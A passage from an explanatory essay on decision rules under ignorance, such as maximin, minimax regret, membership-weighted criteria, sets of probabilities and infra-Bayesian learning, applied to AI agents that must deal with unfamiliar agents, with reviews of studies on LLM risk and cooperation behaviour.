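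The preference was also unstable. When the researchers altered the internal states of two models to imitate sadness, those models moved towards indifference between the urns. The models named in the results are small open ones, and the urn puzzle is so famous that they may have been reproducing textbook answers.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) also gave urn problems to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did so to measure how closely their choices follow expected utility. Helzner explicitly leaves ambiguity aversion aside because the statistical model assumes that the agent assigns probabilities. The same approach could in principle measure how closely an agent follows a version of maximin, although the calculation would be harder.

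*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) finds that 29 models, as a group, are slightly more risk averse than 547 people. But payoffs already reflect aversion to gambles with known odds, so studies of risk like this one do not show how an agent chooses when the odds are unknown.

A model may also never decide under ignorance, because it can make up the missing probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks and whether they would accept contracts to do them. Their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they reported. Smaller models are less consistent. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found that six small models often acted against their own stated probabilities, and changed those probabilities when the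 stakes changed but the evidence did not. Such an agent could appear to follow maximin when it is exaggerating the probability of the worst outcome.

Training greatly reduced these errors. Yamin and colleagues also taught models to recognise when a prompt left out the penalty for a mistake, and to decline to decide. They withheld payoffs, but one could run the same experiment withholding probabilities instead.

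An agent with an unfamiliar partner must also form beliefs about that partner from what it observes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internals of three families of open models in games with hidden information. It found gaps between what the models observed and what they believed, and between what they believed and what they did.

Choices in games are also hard to interpret because an agent's payoffs may differ from the points in the table. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports how 25 models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the last round, as in a one-shot game, all five rules select defection for an agent that cares only about points. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in that round, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time. Claude's written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, so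 it may have cared about more than points.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In the same study, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

An agent can appear cautious for reasons unrelated to any decision rule. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models choosing the next experiment picked candidates with less uncertain results than any of the statistical methods did. But they also stayed close to the candidates already listed in their prompts, and models that reasoned at length stayed even closer. They may have been imitating those examples rather than avoiding uncertainty.

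A good test therefore needs problems in which the rules disagree. The all-pay auction in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), where losers also pay their bids, would not be enough, because maximin selects a bid of zero and a player who didn't think about the opponent at all would bid zero too. *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes a more suitable method, designed to predict human play, that turns maximax, maximin and minimax regret into separate predictions for any payoff table.

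The trip-planning table could be such a test, because insufficient reason, maximin, maximax and minimax regret each select a different act. A tester could split "joins the plan" into two identical columns, or add the discounted package, and see whether the model's choice changes as the rule predicts. The tester would have to tell the model that the payoffs include everything it should care about, and repeat the test with the same numbers in different stories. If the choice changed with the story, the model would not be following any of the rules.

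## Incomplete lists and partial knowledge of the other agents

The trip-planning table assumes that the friend's agent can behave in only four ways and that there is no evidence about which is most likely. Real agents usually can't list everything a stranger's software might do, and they usually know something about how likely the listed behaviours are.

Leaving out a column can make an agent discard the right act. If the modeller had forgotten obstruction, sharing the work would pay 2, 2 and 1, and working alone would pay 1 in every state. Working alone would then be weakly dominated, so any agent that respects admissibility would discard it, even though it is the only act that protects the agent from obstruction. Dominitz and Manski warn that a list of states that is too short makes acts look dominated when they are not, while one that is too long prevents dominated acts from being ruled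 out.

### Behaviour that nobody listed

To handle incomplete lists, Dominitz and Manski give each state s a degree of membership μ(s) in the list, a number from 0 to 1, where classical decision theory allows only 0 or 1. They also add a residual state that covers whatever nobody listed. As an example of what belongs there, they mention a study that reconstructed the US central bank's beliefs from 1960 onwards. The study had to give the bank starting probabilities for three economic models, and it assigned 0.01 to each of the two that economists had not yet developed.

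Degrees of membership need not sum to 1, so a designer can raise the figure for obstruction without lowering any other. Dominitz and Manski propose three properties that a reasonable rule should have:

- If one act is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in one of them, the rule does not rank it lower.
- Payoffs in states with zero membership make no difference.
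- If the rule chooses an act that would be best in a certain state, it still chooses such an act when that state's membership rises and nothing else changes.

They then weight three familiar criteria by membership:

Weighted total(a) = the sum of μ(s) × u(a, s) over all states s

Weighted largest regret(a) = the largest μ(s) × Regret(a, s) over all states s

Weighted security level(a) = the smallest μ(s) × u(a, s) over all states s

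Maximising the weighted total and minimising the weighted largest regret always satisfy all three properties. Weighted maximin often does not, because multiplying a positive payoff by a small weight makes it more likely to be the lowest. If all payoffs are positive, a state with zero membership makes every act's lowest weighted payoff 0, so all the acts tie.

Weighted maximin can also violate the third property. Suppose act a yields 4 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, while act b yields 3 and 6. With memberships of 0.25 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, the weighted security levels are 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the agent chooses a. If the membership of state 1 rises to 1, the levels become 2 and 3, and the agent switches to b, even though a is the better act in state 1. Dominitz and Manski illustrate this failure with negative payoffs, but it cannot happen when payoffs are negative. In that case,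 raising a state's membership lowers the weighted payoffs of both acts in that state, and the act that is better there keeps its advantage.

The problem therefore comes from the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale. Regret has a natural zero, reached when an action achieves the best payoff available in the state, so weighting regret does not cause this problem.

The two successful criteria respond differently to how the modeller divides the states. On a finite list, the weighted total gives the same ranking as a probability-weighted average in which each probability is a state's membership divided by the sum of all memberships. If the modeller splits obstruction into malice and a software fault and gives both the original membership, the weighted total counts obstruction twice, but the weighted largest regret stays the same.

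### An unlisted behaviour with bounded payoffs

The payoffs in the residual state are unknown by definition, so a rule must assume something about them. Dominitz and Manski propose limiting how much better or worse one act could be than another in that state. Suppose the user has ruled out both forms of the joint plan, leaving a choice between sharing the work and working alone. The designer thinks obstruction only half belongs on the list, and gives unlisted behaviour a membership of m. Sharing exposes the user's travel documents to the friend's agent, so the designer judges that working alone would be better by 2 to 6 if that agent did something unforeseen.

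| | Passive | Joins the plan | Obstructs | Own project | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | m |
| Share the work with checks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Unknown |
| Work alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Advantage of working alone | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 6 |

Over the listed states, the weighted total is 5 for sharing and 3.5 for working alone. The residual state raises the total for working alone by between 2m and 6m relative to sharing. Sharing has the higher total if m is below 1/4, and working alone does if m is above 3/4. Between those values, the totals don't determine a ranking, and the agent needs another rule to decide.

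Weighted regret always gives an answer. Over the listed states, the largest weighted regret is 0.5 for sharing and 1 for working alone. Adding the residual state raises the figure for sharing to 6m if 6m is more than 0.5. Working alone has no regret in that state, so its figure stays at 1. The agent therefore works alone if m is above 1/6. When m is 0.2, weighted regret favours working alone even though the weighted total still favours sharing.

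Dominitz and Manski connect such cases with the precautionary principle, which favours acts with well-understood consequences over acts that might turn out unexpectedly badly. In the example, the decision depends heavily on the upper limit. If the designer could imagine a loss of 60 instead of 6, the regret threshold would fall from 1/6 to 1/60, and almost any doubt about the list would stop the agent from sharing. A designer can lower the limit by giving the friend's agent less access, for instance to the travel dates but not the documents. Restricting access is easier to justify than a precise value for m.

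### The Bayesian objection and large worlds

A Bayesian would argue that an agent should use probabilities instead of memberships or any rule for ignorance, since it has to act anyway and some prior, a starting set of probabilities, is always available. Savage proved that an agent whose choices meet his consistency axioms behaves as if it had probabilities and maximised its average payoff. An agent that breaks the axioms may choose oddly. For example, a maximin agent may switch to delegating because of a payment it would receive whichever act it chose.

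AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, uses a general-purpose prior. The prior covers every environment that a computer program can describe, at least in part, and gives each a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true one, though they accept simplicity as a practical aim in designing algorithms. There is little reason to expect a stranger's agent to be simple, since its behavior may depend on a long prompt, a company's policies and its owner's mood.

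Savage himself confined his theory to "small worlds", in which a person can consider every possibility before acting. He called it "preposterous" to apply the theory everywhere. As Ken Binmore reconstructs his view, a person first imagines every course that events might take, asks what she would believe after each, and adjusts these judgements until they fit together. Her prior then summarizes these judgements. If she hasn't done this work, the consistency of her probabilities is no evidence that they are accurate. She cannot do it in a large world, because some events would make her revise the list of states itself.

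Even a short encounter can be too large for this procedure. If two agents with two acts each meet for ten rounds, there are 4¹⁰ possible records of play, which is more than a million. Binmore regards a fully specified game as a small world, where a designer can reasonably use Bayesian methods. An open-ended task with an unfamiliar agent is a much larger world.

This reply shows that consistency does not make an invented prior trustworthy, but not that a rough prior leads to worse decisions than a worst-case rule. An agent with some evidence would be foolish to discard that evidence just because it lacks exact figures.

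### Sets of probabilities

An agent can keep such evidence without false precision by working with every probability distribution that fits it. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule of this kind, maxmin expected utility. The agent calculates an act's average payoff under each distribution in its set and judges the act by the lowest:

Lowest average(a) = the smallest average payoff of a over all distributions in the set

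The Hurwicz version also uses the highest average:

Score(a) = α × highest average(a) + (1 − α) × lowest average(a)

If the set contains every possible distribution, these two rules are the ordinary maximin and Hurwicz rules. If it contains only one, both rules maximise the average payoff under that distribution.

Suppose past dealings with similar agents suggest that the probability of the friend's agent joining the plan is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability of it obstructing the plan is at most 0.1. How the remaining probability divides between staying passive and pursuing its own project is unknown. The least favourable distribution for sharing the work puts 0.2 on joining, 0.1 on obstruction and 0.7 on the agent's own project, which gives an average of 0.4 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.1.

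| Act | Lowest average | Highest average | Largest average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the work with checks | **1.1** | 2 | 1.3 |
| Work alone | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Stake everything on the joint plan | 0.8 | **2.4** | 1.6 |
| Joint plan with a fallback | 0.6 | 2.2 | **1** |

Under maximin, the agent worked alone when it had no probabilities. With these loose limits, it shares the work under maxmin expected utility. Under the Hurwicz version, it shares the work if α is below 3/7 and stakes everything if α is above 3/7. If it minimises the largest average regret, it still chooses the fallback, whose regret is 1 in every state and therefore under every distribution.

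Splitting a column does no harm here if the limits apply to the copies together. For example, if obstruction has a probability of at most 0.1 and is split into malice and software faults, their combined probability is still at most 0.1. But the limits need supporting evidence, and narrower limits need more of it. Dominitz and Manski's paper on superintelligence quotes Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

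### When a model stops making predictions

Some of the programs in the mixture AIXI uses to model its surroundings predict what will happen for a while and then produce nothing more, so the probabilities they give to the possible next events sum to less than 1. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is equally natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. It could then belong to any continuation, so the agent has a set of distributions. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that uses the worst of them.

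The two readings give the same values when rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation is then to receive nothing from that point on. Otherwise they can differ, as in one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 each round. Action 2 has a 1/2 chance each round of ending the predictions, and gives a reward of 2 if it doesn't. The first round's reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later round has half the weight of the one before. If missing predictions mean death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If they mean ignorance, and every reward must be 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per round, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better policy.

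Interpreting the gap as ignorance shows where a pessimistic rule could apply, but Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that it does not by itself justify pessimism.

### Learning with sets of probabilities

Hypotheses about other agents can themselves be incomplete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe fairly well what happens when the robot pushes a chair, but only a set of probability distributions can describe what the people around it will do. In the paper's framework, each hypothesis assigns such a set to each of the agent's decisions. In each round, the environment may choose any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

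The agent does not know which hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy measure its regret against the payoff that a true hypothesis would let it guarantee:

Regret = number of rounds × highest guaranteed average payoff − total payoff earned

Suppose delegating a task is worth 3 if a counterpart helps and 0 if it doesn't. Under the hypothesis that the counterpart helps at least half the time, whatever has happened before, delegating guarantees an average of at least 1.5 per task. Under the stronger hypothesis that it helps at least 80% of the time, delegating guarantees at least 2.4. If both hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret must average about 2.4 or more per task in the long run.

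Appel and Kosoy prove that in two broad classes of problem, regret can be kept growing only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For tasks that repeat in episodes, the previous bound grew with the number of episodes to the power 2/3. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, the previous bound is 10,000 and the new one is 1,000.

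The guarantee still covers only the worst case, and it may be a poor standard for cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a counterpart playing grim trigger cooperates until the agent defects, then defects forever. A hypothesis that treats rounds separately must allow for that defection in any round, so cooperating guarantees the agent 0 and defecting guarantees it 1. An agent that always defects has no regret by this measure, although it would have earned 3 per round by always cooperating. This is less of a problem if the agent meets a new counterpart in each episode and chooses a policy for the whole episode.

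The algorithms are also slow. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case in which payoffs are linear and linear equations constrain the average outcome of each act. It proves that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

Kosoy and Pathak also explain why learning agents can't just list one another's possible strategies. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a known class, and each wants to do well against every member. A strategy that achieves this may not belong to the class itself. If Bob's doesn't, Alice faces a strategy missing from her list. This is the "grain of truth" problem. Finding a broad, natural class that contains the strategies for learning to do well against its members is still an open problem.

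### The price of a wrong prior

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that uses sets of this kind. The infra-Bayesian framework combines worst-case evaluation with a rule for learning from evidence. The rule accounts for what the agent would have received if events had gone differently, so that the agent's later choices agree with its original plan.

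In the main comparison, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying option also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and considers the worst case. The Bayesian agents shown here assign a fixed prior probability to being in a risky world and maximise their average payoff under that prior.

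| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case evaluation protected the agent as well as an accurate prior did, and far better than a badly wrong one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6, equal to the loss from taking the worse option 99 times.

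The comparison puts the Bayesian agent at a disadvantage, however. The reported regrets imply that each use of the trapped option adds 9.6 to regret on average, so the chance of the large loss must be about 1%. A Bayesian agent that knew which option gave the higher reward would then avoid the trapped option whenever it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. Even equal weights on safe and risky worlds would have protected it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against confident priors, but not against cautious ones.

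### Evidence of unknown quality

Maximin also tends to ignore evidence when an agent doesn't know how good that evidence is. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) shows why minimax regret avoids this. Suppose a stranger's agent is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and a review calls it reliable. The review is correct with some probability q between 1/2 and 1, where 1/2 would make it worthless. The user's agent must state a probability b that the stranger's agent is reliable, and its penalty is the squared difference between b and the truth (1 if reliable, 0 if unreliable).

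If the agent ignores the review and states 1/2, its penalty is 1/4 whatever the value of q. If it states 3/4 and the review is worthless, its expected penalty is 5/16. Stating any number other than 1/2 raises the worst-case expected penalty, so a maximin agent ignores the review.

Regret measures how far the agent falls short of someone who knows q and states it. The shortfall from stating b is (q − b)². Ignoring the review risks a shortfall of 1/4, which occurs if the review was perfect. Stating 3/4 limits the shortfall to 1/16, whether the review was perfect or worthless, and no other statement guarantees a smaller one. The minimax regret agent therefore states 3/4, halfway between ignoring the review and trusting it fully.

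The agent's largest regret across all possible review qualities stays above zero however many reviews there are, because the worst quality for the agent gets closer to worthless as the number of reviews n grows, at a rate of 1/√n. But if the reviews come from one source of fixed quality that is even slightly informative, the agent eventually learns the truth. It learns slowly because it always allows for the possibility that the source is nearly worthless. In large samples, cutting its error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes roughly four times as many reviews, compared with about twice as many for someone who knew the source's quality.

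Che and colleagues assume that a favourable signal is never evidence of unreliability. This assumption is reasonable for reviews by independent customers, but not for a stranger's own record on small tasks if the stranger may be building trust to betray it later. Minimax regret then needs some limit on how misleading the record can be.

### Learning the conventions of a group

A designer may know something about a group of potential partners without having met any of them. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, ask whether it is enough to know that the members are rational and get on with each other. An agent counts as rational if it has low external regret against any partner. Two agents get on if they do about as well together as they would in some equilibrium, provided no other equilibrium is better for both.

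These assumptions do not guarantee that an outsider can cooperate with the group, because its members may rely on an arbitrary convention. Suppose they open every encounter with a handshake, a sequence of k moves that signals their preferences. An outsider that gets the handshake wrong looks like an impostor, so its partner protects itself and may never reveal what it wants. In the worst case, the outsider's altruistic regret, which is the partner's loss compared with a good equilibrium, is as large as it can be.

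With ten possible moves and a handshake of two, the outsider has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing its own part. The two sides' moves together can form 10,000 different openings. If all are equally likely, Loftin and colleagues' formula for the chance of failure implies that the outsider must have seen about 9,500 of them to keep that chance below 5%. In general, the number needed grows like N²ᵏ, where N is the number of moves. (The proof also gives N³ᵏ at one point, but this appears to be a slip.)

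With enough records of the group, the outsider can imitate its members at first and then commit to a strategy, as Çelikok and colleagues' assistant does. Loftin and colleagues bound the error from imperfect imitation by

N²⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ × D × t² × log K / K,

where t is the number of rounds imitated, D is the number of possible preferences and K is the number of recorded encounters. Take two moves, two possible preferences and three rounds of imitation. About 614,000 records are then enough to bring this bound down to 0.1. Imitating all of a ten-round game would take about 220 billion by the same formula. These figures are sufficient, not necessary, and a real group with few habits might need far fewer.

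Both assumptions matter. If the members are rational but don't work well together, they may settle into outcomes that are bad for everyone, and an outsider may not learn to do better even from unlimited records of those outcomes. If they work well together but are not rational, the outsider has to imitate them without ever making a mistake.

The records must also include what each party wanted, which ordinary transaction logs seldom do. Companies whose agents are meant to work together could make much of this learning unnecessary by publishing their handshakes. An outsider would then know how to start an encounter, but it would still have to judge whether a counterpart that gives the right handshake belongs to the group.
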